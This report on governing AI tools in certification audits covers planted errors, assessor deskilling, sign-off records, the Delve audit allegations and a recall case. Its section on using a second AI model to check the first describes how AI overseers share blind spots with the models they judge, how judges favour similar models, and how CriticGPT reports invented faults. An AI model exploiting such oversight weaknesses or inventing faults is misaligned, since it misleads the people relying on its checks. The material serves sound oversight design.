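The detection rate for planted errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the assessors checked every row and found 14 real errors in the same tables. If they noticed 70% of the real errors, as they did with the planted ones, the tables contained about 20 real errors (14 divided by 0.7), and six remain. That condition is hard to meet. If the planted errors are single wrong dates, for example, they are easier to notice than a missing record, and the estimate will be too low. Blind re-performance is slower,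 but it can uncover kinds of error that nobody would have thought to plant.

Planting errors may also counter the prevalence effect by making them less rare. With six planted errors in the improved tool's table, about one "met" row in 20 would be wrong instead of one in 57. But airport screeners search images, and it is not known whether the method also improves document checking.

Bertović's results tentatively suggest putting the planted errors early. Trainees who noticed their first error among the first seven flaws accepted 2.9 of the seven errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who noticed it later (d = 0.82). Careful trainees may have both noticed errors sooner and accepted fewer, but an early error may also have made some trainees more alert, since the order of the images was random and those who met an error earlier tended to notice one earlier. Dratsch and colleagues, by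 contrast, began with ten correct suggestions.

Assessors should know that the body plants errors, but not when or where, much as auditors in Gujarat knew about the back-checks. In a short, announced trial, assessors would be more careful than usual. Bertović recounts a 2009 study in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that normally took them far less time, because they feared their superiors would judge them. They returned to their usual pace when the researchers assured them of anonymity. A body that wants to know how its assessors normally work should therefore plant errors throughout the year and report pooled results at first.

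### Assessors who can only check

An assessor who works from AI tables for years may lose the ability to assess without them, and a new assessor may never learn how. For auditors, the evidence so far is mostly predictions and worries rather than measured skill loss. University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* reports that some auditors are concerned about relying too much on AI and losing skills.

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments but do not yet have results. Auditors would either complete a task on bank loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. The researchers would then measure junior auditors' motivation and the quality of more senior auditors' judgement on a later task. They predict that having AI do the task will lower both, because auditors who feel that their effort makes no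 difference search less widely and think less deeply. Even if they are right, the experiments would show an effect within one session, not a loss of skill over years.

Holmstrom and Peters also argue, independently of their experiments, that auditors learn judgement on the job, starting with simple tasks early in their careers, and that those tasks are the easiest to automate. In certification, they would include comparing a calibration register with a procedure. A trainee who has done that 50 times knows to look for a register's second sheet.

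In the table of radiologists' results, the inexperienced did almost as well as the very experienced when the AI was right, so a certification body that looked only at ordinary cases might conclude that it no longer needed experts. The gap appeared when the AI was wrong, which is the situation the human check exists for. The experiment compared different people, so it can't prove that practice caused the difference. But if practice did, assessors who rely on AI could gradually lose, through lack of practice, the skill they need to catch its errors.

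New assessors should therefore learn to make their own assessments before they start checking the AI's. They could do their first audits without AI conclusions, under an experienced auditor, and then move to tables with some of the AI's verdicts hidden until they have given their own. The cases the body built for tool validation are good practice material because mistakes on them don't harm a client.

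Experienced assessors need practice too. The blind rows in a live audit provide some, and testing the group yearly on reference cases, without the tool, would show whether its results are falling. The cases need to be new to the assessors but similar in difficulty from year to year, or a change in the results may reflect the test rather than their skill.

All this takes hours that the tool was supposed to save. A trainee who assesses 200 requirements by hand spends about 33 hours on documents that the software processes in seconds, and no client will want to pay for those hours. But the reference answers for validating a tool come from assessors who can work without one, so a certification body that stops training them will eventually be unable to tell whether its next tool works well.

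## Using a second AI system to help with checking

A second AI system can take over some of the searching in a check, and unlike an assessor, it doesn't lose concentration after 100 correct rows. The certification body could use one to repeat the valve maker's assessment, to criticise the original tool's conclusions, or to find passages for the assessor to read. Each use leaves her with different work:

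| Use | What goes in | What comes out | What the assessor still judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat assessment | The 200 requirements and the client's files | A second table of 200 AI conclusions | Which system is right where the tables differ, and whether both are wrong where they match |
| Criticism | A requirement, the AI conclusion and its evidence | Objections, each with a quoted passage | Whether each objection is real, and what the critic overlooked |
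| Finding evidence | A requirement and the client's files | Passages for and against, with page numbers but no verdict | What the passages mean, whether they are enough, and whether any are missing |

Having a second model repeat the assessment could save the reviewer the most time, because she can go straight to the rows where the two tables differ. But this works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the original tool. A model that critiques the original assessment has the same limitation, because it will miss errors it would have made itself.

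### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the second model misses 40% of nonconformities, and its mistakes are unrelated to the original tool's. Of the 12 nonconformities the original tool missed, it would mark about seven "not met" and miss the other five. Suppose it also raises two false alarms among the 168 rows that are right. The assessor would then have nine disputed rows, which take 72 minutes at eight minutes each, and seven of them would be real nonconformities. If she instead checked 30 rows at random, she would spend four hours and find about two nonconformities.

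Suppose the second model has the same blind spots as the first. It also never receives the second sheet of the calibration register, and it mistakes written procedures for proof of what people did. It might then catch only one of the 12 errors.

| Among the 180 "met" rows | Unrelated mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Missed nonconformities still hidden | 4.8 | 11 |
| Rows on which the two models agree | 95% | 98% |
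| Agreed rows that are wrong | 2.8% | 6.2% |

Before the second model's check, 6.7% of the "met" rows were wrong. If the two models share blind spots, the second model's agreement barely lowers that rate. Shared blind spots also make the models agree more often, so a supplier that advertises 98% agreement between its models may be describing a weakness. The certification body can't tell whether it is from the two tables alone.

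### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the match rate was 42%, versus 13% by chance.

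Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In the same study, sharing a provider raised the rate by about two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on the other. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their providers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

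These percentages don't apply directly to the valve maker's table. Each row has only one possible wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong about a row always agree. The certification body needs to know how often the second model is wrong on the rows where the original tool is wrong.

A test on Colombian law comes closer to judging against written rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, which had to answer from memory. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models differed in useful ways. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The vote did worse because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

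Some of the hardest questions in that test depended on a government resolution that nobody had given the models. For each of these questions, at most one of the 15 models answered correctly. The second sheet of the calibration register could cause the same problem, since adding models doesn't help if none of them receives it.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. A standard calculation from the pairwise figures had predicted about seven. Chen also gave models 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were provided, but every model failed on ten of the questions without them, as graded by a panel of five models. Multiple-choice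 tests may therefore underestimate how often models would share a mistake in a finding they draft themselves.

Some pairs of models are more independent than others, and it may be possible to identify them without a set of known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them together, since texts that share patterns compress better. Among 38 models, shared failure beyond chance was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar ones, though it never disappeared. Differences in the meaning of the texts showed no such pattern. Tieman and Markou did not test whether dissimilar models work better together, so the method could help a certification body draw up a shortlist but not replace a test on audit files.

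*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, adds that using different models does not protect against a fault in the specification they share. If the certification body's list of 200 requirements leaves out the 2024 climate amendment to ISO 9001, both models will assess the valve maker against superseded text.

### Models that judge other models

A second model acting as a critic judges whether an answer it did not write is right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from 39 others without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that behaved like them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although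 the Llama model had scored higher when the same questions were multiple-choice (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

This favouritism needs no motive, because a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found the same effect, and also found that judges marked down models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A critic weaker than the assessment tool would therefore raise false objections, and even a strong critic would accept the mistakes it shares with the tool.

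The models in both studies are now old. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be free of the problem.

### Critics and invented faults

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to critique computer code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on those rankings. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer, and comments on quoted parts of the answer.

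CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes examining each example. But it also reported many more trivial or non-existent problems than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the critiques but didn't know which setting was best.

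A certification body would have to choose a setting too. Suppose that on a strict setting, a critic objects to 15 of the valve maker's "met" rows, and six of the objections are correct. On a looser setting, it objects to 60 rows, and nine of the objections are correct. The assessor needs two hours to check the strict list and six more to check the looser one, which yields three more nonconformities. If she spent those six hours randomly checking rows that weren't on the strict list, she would find only one or two on average, so the longer list may still be worthwhile. The extra objections also add risk, because a persuasive one could lead her to change a correct row.

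Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented faults than CriticGPT alone. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. An assessor who worked this way would filter out false objections but would not find many of the nonconformities the AI had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates the critic's value a little, since the people who saw its critiques may have been swayed by them. Still, it suggests that a critic can point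 people to mistakes in work that has already passed a check.

The code samples were mostly short and contained in a single file, and the study did not cover bugs spread over many lines. Nonconformities that only show up when someone compares two documents are harder to find than anything in this test.

### Showing evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared ways of presenting an AI system's work to the people checking it. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. People recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, much as an assessor judges whether records support a conclusion. An AI fact-checker checked the same sentences by searching the web, choosing quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual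 people were right on 75.1%.

The researchers ran the fact-checker up to 50 times per sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the majority vote of several people was right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

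They then tried nine kinds of AI help, with a different group of people for each and another group working unaided. On the 280 difficult sentences, four of these conditions gave the following results for individual accuracy:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
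| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but made people rely on it too much when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The two-sided arguments may have failed because they were very long and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

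This supports giving the valve maker's auditors an evidence finder that shows them the calibration register but not its own conclusion. The fact-checker's confidence was fairly reliable here, unlike the scores in Negi and colleagues' tests on security policies, so a certification body shouldn't assume that it can identify difficult rows as easily.

In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, they were right on 82.7% of all the sentences without help, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence display no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made it worse. Experienced auditors may resemble this practised group more than the beginners. If so, an evidence finder might save them time without making them more accurate, and showing them verdicts could make them less accurate. However, the participants were not auditors,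 and they could search the public web, whereas an auditor depends on what the client provides.

### When a second system adds information

A second system is most useful when it works from different evidence, so it should search the valve maker's files itself instead of relying on the passages the original tool found. For the requirement on measuring instruments, it could look specifically for lapsed dates.

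The second system should also reach its own result before it sees the original one, since a model that is first shown a finding of "met" tends to justify it. A system used to critique the original conclusion has to see it eventually, but the certification body can have the system record its own verdict first.

A different model helps slightly more than another run of the same one. In one of Chen's tests, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. On mathematics problems, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

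The body then has to measure what the second system adds, separately from its accuracy. Suppose the validation cases contain 300 nonconformities and the original tool misses 120. Model A finds 240 of the 300, including 60 of the 120 that the tool missed. Model B finds only 210, but they include 90 of the 120. Model B is therefore the better second reader despite finding fewer nonconformities overall, provided it doesn't raise many more false alarms. If both models contradict the reference answer on a case, an assessor should recheck that answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traced some of the agreement among 37 models on supposedly wrong answers to flaws in the test itself.

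Planted errors can measure a critic's performance in daily use. However, the result is too favourable if staff plant them by altering rows that the original tool correctly marked "not met", because one AI system has already found those nonconformities. To test for shared blind spots, the body needs nonconformities that the original tool missed in real assessments, taken from validation or blind re-performance. A second system that repeats the assessment does not use the altered table, so to test it the body has to plant the error in a test copy of the client's files, for example by changing a calibration date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again whenever a model is updated.

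### Disputes the assessor cannot settle

Suppose the valve maker machines a part to a tolerance of ±0.01 mm, and the calibration certificate for its micrometer gives a measurement uncertainty of 0.004 mm. The original tool reports the micrometer as suitable because the uncertainty is less than a quarter of the total tolerance of 0.02 mm. The second model reports a nonconformity because the uncertainty is more than a tenth of the total tolerance. Engineers use both rules of thumb, and ISO 9001 requires suitable equipment but doesn't set a ratio. An auditor who knows little about measurement can confirm every number and still not know which conclusion is right.

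If she picks the explanation that reads better, she is judging the writing rather than the measurement. A third model could break the tie, but it may share a mistake with one of the others. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that, on a hard set of questions, a majority vote did worse than the group's best member by an average of ten percentage points. Validation results would show which system is usually more reliable on measurement, but not whether it is right about this micrometer.

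The dispute was still useful, because without the second model she would probably have accepted "met". She can now ask the valve maker how it decided that the micrometer was suitable, check whether the customer's contract sets a ratio, and take the question to a measurement specialist. If the certification body has no such specialist and can't bring one in, it lacks the competence to judge that requirement, even if it runs more models.

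## Sign-off, records and responsibility

At the end of the valve maker's audit, an assessor signs for the conclusions she has checked, a reviewer signs that the evidence is sufficient, and a decision-maker signs for the certificate. As with the eight-second approval, a reader can't tell from the signatures alone whether anyone examined the evidence.

### What a signature needs behind it

A signature is useful only if the signer could have noticed that a conclusion was wrong and could have refused to sign. The signer needs competence, access to the evidence, time, authority to refuse and no stake in the conclusion. Without these, the certification body has accountability without oversight, in TIC Council's terms.

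The auditor's competence has to fit the requirement being assessed. An auditor who knows document control well may not be competent to sign off the measurement uncertainty of a micrometer. UKAS expects staff to be able to recognise unexpected AI outputs and judge what they mean (clause 2.2.2), and the body to have access to technical experts, internal or external (clause 2.2.4). The auditor can then rely on a specialist's opinion, provided the file names the specialist.

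A decision-maker needs access to the client's own files. If she sees only the finished table, she can judge only whether it is complete and consistent, so her signature can't cover more than that. It helps if each signature states its scope. "I opened the evidence for 80 of the 200 rows and changed three" is far more informative than "approved".

The schedule largely determines how much time is available for checks. Eighty checks of eight minutes each take 10 hours and 40 minutes, so a certification body that schedules three hours for them has already decided that most will be superficial or skipped.

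A decision-maker can have the authority to refuse certification on paper but not in practice. If approving takes one click, while refusing means writing a justification, postponing the certificate and taking a call from the sales manager, most people will find reasons to approve. The certification body could ask for a short reason for either decision and check what happened to the last ten refusals. If a manager overturned all ten without new evidence, the decision-maker has no real authority to refuse.

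Financial stakes are the easiest to see, as in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. A bonus for each closed file would have a similar effect inside a certification body. The manager who bought the AI tool has a less obvious stake, since every correction makes the purchase look worse. The rule that separates the decision-maker from the audit team still allows that manager to make the decision.

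### A record an outsider can follow

A year later, an assessor from the accreditation body opens the valve maker's file and wants to know whether anyone checked the row on measuring instruments. The invented record below would let her follow the check, but a note that reads "AI output checked" would not.

| Entry | Example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Version 4.2, with its settings | Look up the validation results for that version |
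| Inputs | 61 client files, each with a digital fingerprint, and the edition of ISO 9001 | Run the tool again on the same material |
| AI conclusion | "Met", citing the procedure and sheet 1 of the register | Read the tool's text as it was before anyone edited it |
| Evidence opened | Sheets 1 and 2 of the register | Open the same pages |
| Assessor's own judgement | "Not met", entered before the AI verdict appeared | Distinguish an independent judgement from agreement |
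| Change and reason | Changed to "not met": micrometer 14 due 3 March, used in May | Compare the reason with the evidence |
| Time spent | Nine minutes | Spot rows that someone approved in seconds |
| Name | The auditor and her qualification for machining | Ask her about it |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so the outsider can confirm that the archived register is the one the tool received.

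Software can fill in most of these entries to save the auditor time, but it should not write her judgement or her reason, because only those two entries come from her. Neither she nor her manager should be able to edit the log afterwards. UKAS wants AI systems secured against tampering and loss (clause 4.2.3), and the log needs the same protection.

### What the record proves

A sign-off record can disprove a check more easily than it can prove one. If an auditor never opened a sheet, she can't have seen the lapsed date on it. If she approved 200 rows in four minutes, she didn't check them. But if she had the right sheet open for nine minutes, she could have been reading it carefully or talking on the phone about something else. The name on the record shows only whose account was used.

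The outsider can learn more by judging ten rows again from the evidence listed. Where her answers differ from those in the log, she has probably found errors, however diligent the log looks. Matching answers mean the conclusions are probably right, though the auditor may have agreed with a correct tool without thinking. The logged times also lose their value once managers use them to rank staff, because people will learn to leave files open. They are better used to find checks that were impossibly fast.

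A certification body might be tempted to condense all this into the share of AI conclusions that its assessors change. A very low share can mean almost anything. In each of these cases, an assessor checks 180 rows marked "met" and changes an average of 1.2 of them, or 0.7%:

| Wrong rows | Share she notices | Rows changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
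| 1.3 | 90% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The 0.7% could mean that the tool is accurate or that the assessors approve everything. To find out which, the body needs the second column, which it can estimate with planted errors or blind re-performance. It can also compare assessors. If two assessors use the same tool on similar clients, and over many audits one changes 3% of rows and the other none, the tool can't explain the difference. A high rate of changes isn't reassuring in itself either, since some may turn right answers into wrong ones.

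### The accusations against Delve

The dispute over Delve, an American compliance software company, is largely about whether auditors did any work before signing. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company, which reached a $300 million valuation, after dropping out of MIT in 2023, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous author called DeepDelver, who had compared notes with other Delve customers, accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions for them.

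The accusations cover two products that are easy to confuse. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It is not a certificate, and the accreditation system for certification bodies does not cover it. The Type II version also covers how well a company's security controls worked over a period. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, like the valve maker's ISO 9001 certificate, comes from a certification body that an accreditation body may have assessed. DeepDelver alleges that Delve sent most SOC 2 work to Accorp and most ISO 27001 work to Gradient, and that the two firms are connected.

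The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to draft reports. DeepDelver counted 575 files, 494 of them SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. The detailed comparison covers the SOC 2 reports, so it shows little about how ISO 27001 audits were done.

The widely repeated figure of 493 out of 494 is the number of files containing one particular sentence about security software, in the part that describes the client's systems. Some of the files seem to have been tests, with "g" or "sdf" in place of the client's name. Companies that buy the same template will share sentences, so this figure alone doesn't show that nobody audited them.

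The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor could not test how the client communicated changes in key personnel, because there had been no significant changes. If each client had only a one in 20 chance of such a change during its audit period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be less than two in a million. One client replaced the standard description of its systems with its own detailed one, but DeepDelver says its report still had the same controls and conclusions as the rest.

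DeepDelver also alleges that some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results while they still lacked the client's signature, company description and network diagram. IANS Research summarises further allegations that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports rated controls as effective despite missing evidence on access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

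Drafts can change before anyone signs them, so DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports. In the examples shown, the auditor's digital signature was the only difference. DeepDelver claims that the same holds for every other company in the spreadsheet, but the post demonstrates this for only a few.

DeepDelver attributes the identical text to templates, so we can learn almost nothing from the case about the accuracy of AI. If the allegations are true, audit firms signed conclusions they had not reached, and they could have done the same with text from an excellent language model.

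### Delve's denial and the consequences

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the claims point by point. The company says it gives customers a draft report to edit and gives auditors access to the evidence. It says independent, licensed auditors then test the controls, and only they issue the final reports. It expects reports to overlap because many clients adopt the same set of controls, and says auditors supply the report templates. It describes pre-filled board minutes and policies as starting points that customers are responsible for finalising. In a later announcement, Delve added that independent firms also issue the ISO 27001 certificates.

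A shared set of controls would explain why the reports list the same controls, but not why 259 companies had the same test results. Placeholder text could explain the results in the drafts if the auditors replaced it after testing, but the final reports that DeepDelver shows suggest they did not. A log showing who wrote each test result, when, and what evidence they had opened first would settle most of the argument.

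In early April, Kaushik apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He also alleged that the author had fabricated claims and that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal data. Such a theft would explain how the files got out, but it has no bearing on whether auditors tested anything.

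Kaushik promised free repeat audits for all active customers, direct contact between customers and auditors, and the removal of audit firms that didn't meet Delve's standards. Delve also stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". These changes address the points at which an auditor's signature could become a formality, but they don't amount to an admission. According to the blog Development Corporate, Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve.

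The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, dropped the company. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the clients that said they were moving to competitors. A proposed class action alleges that Delve, the recruiting firm Mercor and another supplier negligently failed to protect personal data exposed in a breach in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*.

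The AICPA says on its page *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against members found to have broken professional standards, avoided peer review (inspection of their work by other accountants) or worked without a licence, and it can refer cases to the state boards that license accountants. These measures are aimed at the people who signed, because the AICPA has no comparable power over a software company. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, published by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports that the AICPA's peer review body has told reviewers to flag identical testing across different clients.

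Companies that receive these reports can make a simpler comparison themselves. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should make readers curious, and that they should ask who performed the audit and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also relays a warning that organisations that relied on a flawed report may end up liable.

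### Who answers for a wrong conclusion

According to Delve, the software company supplies drafts, the customer finalises its own documents and the auditor is responsible for the opinion. This division is clear, but it protects readers of the auditor's report only if the auditor actually tests what the other two have prepared.

The body that issued the certificate remains accountable, even if its software missed a problem. UKAS also holds the body responsible for its own impartiality, whatever AI it uses (clause 3.1.2). Whether anyone owes damages depends on the contracts and national law.

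Within the body, the fair question is what each person could have known and done. Suppose that an auditor checked the row on measuring instruments and micrometer 14 still got through:

| What went wrong | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|
| The auditor had both sheets and enough time, but opened only the first | The auditor |
| The schedule allowed two minutes for a check that takes eight | The managers who set the schedule |
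| The upload program dropped sheet 2, and validation had never included a file with two sheets | The person who authorised the tool, and the supplier if it had promised that the program read whole files |
| The file showed that nobody had looked at calibration records, but the certificate went out anyway | The reviewer and the decision-maker |
| The valve maker deliberately left out sheet 2 | The valve maker |

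Several of these can be true at once. The auditor is the easiest to blame because her name is in the record, and the supplier may be the hardest to hold responsible if its contract limits its liability or requires a person to check every output. A certification body that disciplines whoever signed, without asking whether she had the time and evidence she needed, will probably get more cautious wording from its auditors but no better checks.

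Some duties belong to managers from the start. UKAS wants the body to assign responsibility for overseeing each AI system effectively, reporting regularly to top management on its performance, and considering the risks to competence, consistency and impartiality (clause 2.1.2). It also wants an impact assessment for each system, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use (clause 2.3.1). It is surely foreseeable that auditors might copy rows without reading the evidence, so a body that never considered this can hardly treat it as one employee's lapse.

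### Faulty work, disclosure and complaints

The June 2025 UKAS bulletin sets out what should happen when an AI system's outputs turn out to be faulty. It is only guidance, but an accreditation assessor may well ask how a body that ignores it meets the underlying standards.

The body should decide in advance who manages faulty work and who may authorise work to resume. It should also halt faulty work, trace affected results, notify clients and recall reports where necessary (clause 5.3.1). Someone also has to decide whether the faulty work is acceptable. The body records the fault and every action taken (clause 5.3.2), and takes corrective action if the fault could recur (clause 5.3.3).

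Under clause 5.4.1, the information a certification body publishes about validation and monitoring should also cover how it uses AI in its services in every region where it operates, but the clause doesn't mention error rates. A body could therefore comply by describing a careful validation without disclosing that its tool misses two in five nonconformities.

Clients should also have a clear way to complain about an AI output they believe to be wrong, and to seek redress where appropriate (clause 5.4.2). The body acknowledges the complaint, gathers the information needed to judge it, reports on progress, and gives formal notice when it has finished. People who were not previously involved in the matter make or approve the decision (clause 5.5.6).

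Clients will mostly use the complaints process to contest false alarms, so complaints about missed nonconformities have to come from someone else, such as a customer with a faulty part or an auditor who has noticed that colleagues approve rows without reading them. Under the bulletin, the process should also accept challenges raised through whistleblowing, which covers the auditor (clause 5.5.1), and nobody should suffer discrimination for raising one (clause 5.5.2).

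### A recall after six months

In an invented case, a supplier updates the program that uploads client files. After the update on 2 March, the program passes only the first sheet of each spreadsheet to the AI tool. The body's weekly test cases don't reveal the fault because none of them has a second sheet. On 1 September, an assessor who is redoing some rows without seeing the tool's results finds lapsed calibration dates that the tool should have reported. Since the update, the body has certified 120 clients with the tool's help, including the valve maker, and 14 more audits await a decision.

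The person responsible for the tool takes it out of service and holds back the 14 reports. Because each audit record includes the software version, the certification body can then date the fault by running stored files through the versions from before and after 2 March and seeing where the results change. Without a record of the version, it would have to suspect every certificate issued since it first used the tool.

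If the body knew only that 120 clients were affected, with about 180 "met" rows each, it would have 21,600 rows to check again. At eight minutes a row, that is 2,880 hours. The records make the job much smaller:

1. Only 45 of the clients had supplied spreadsheets with more than one sheet.
2. Among those clients, 360 "met" rows concern subjects that the missing sheets cover, such as calibration or complaints.
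3. For 150 of those rows, the log shows that an assessor had opened the missing sheets herself.
4. The other 210 rows need a new check, which takes 28 hours.

The body also checks a random 30 of the 150 rows, because an assessor can open a sheet without reading it properly. This takes another four hours. If the body finds errors, it checks all 150 rows.

Suppose the 30 rows are all correct and the 210 contain 16 missed nonconformities at 12 clients. Ten of the clients have only minor nonconformities, such as an outdated form, and correct them in the usual way. The other two have major ones, so the body sends an auditor and suspends a certificate if the client can't fix the problem quickly.

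The valve maker is one of the two, because sheet 2 lists several overdue instruments besides micrometer 14. The company has these instruments recalibrated. If they still measure correctly, the parts are probably fine. If one has drifted by 0.02 mm, twice the permitted deviation on some parts, the company has to find out which parts its machinists measured with it and who bought them. Suspending the certificate does not recall the parts already sold. The bulletin provides for notifying the client where necessary but does not mention the client's customers, who may therefore depend on the valve maker to warn them.

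The supplier repairs the upload program, and the body validates the system again, this time with files that have several sheets. It adds some of those files to the weekly test cases and updates its risk assessment. A named person then authorises the tool's return to service.

The bulletin says uninvolved people should decide or approve the outcome of complaints, but it sets no such condition for deciding whether faulty work is acceptable. The manager who authorised the tool could therefore also decide that 16 missed nonconformities don't justify telling anyone. Someone who had no part in buying or approving the tool should make that decision.
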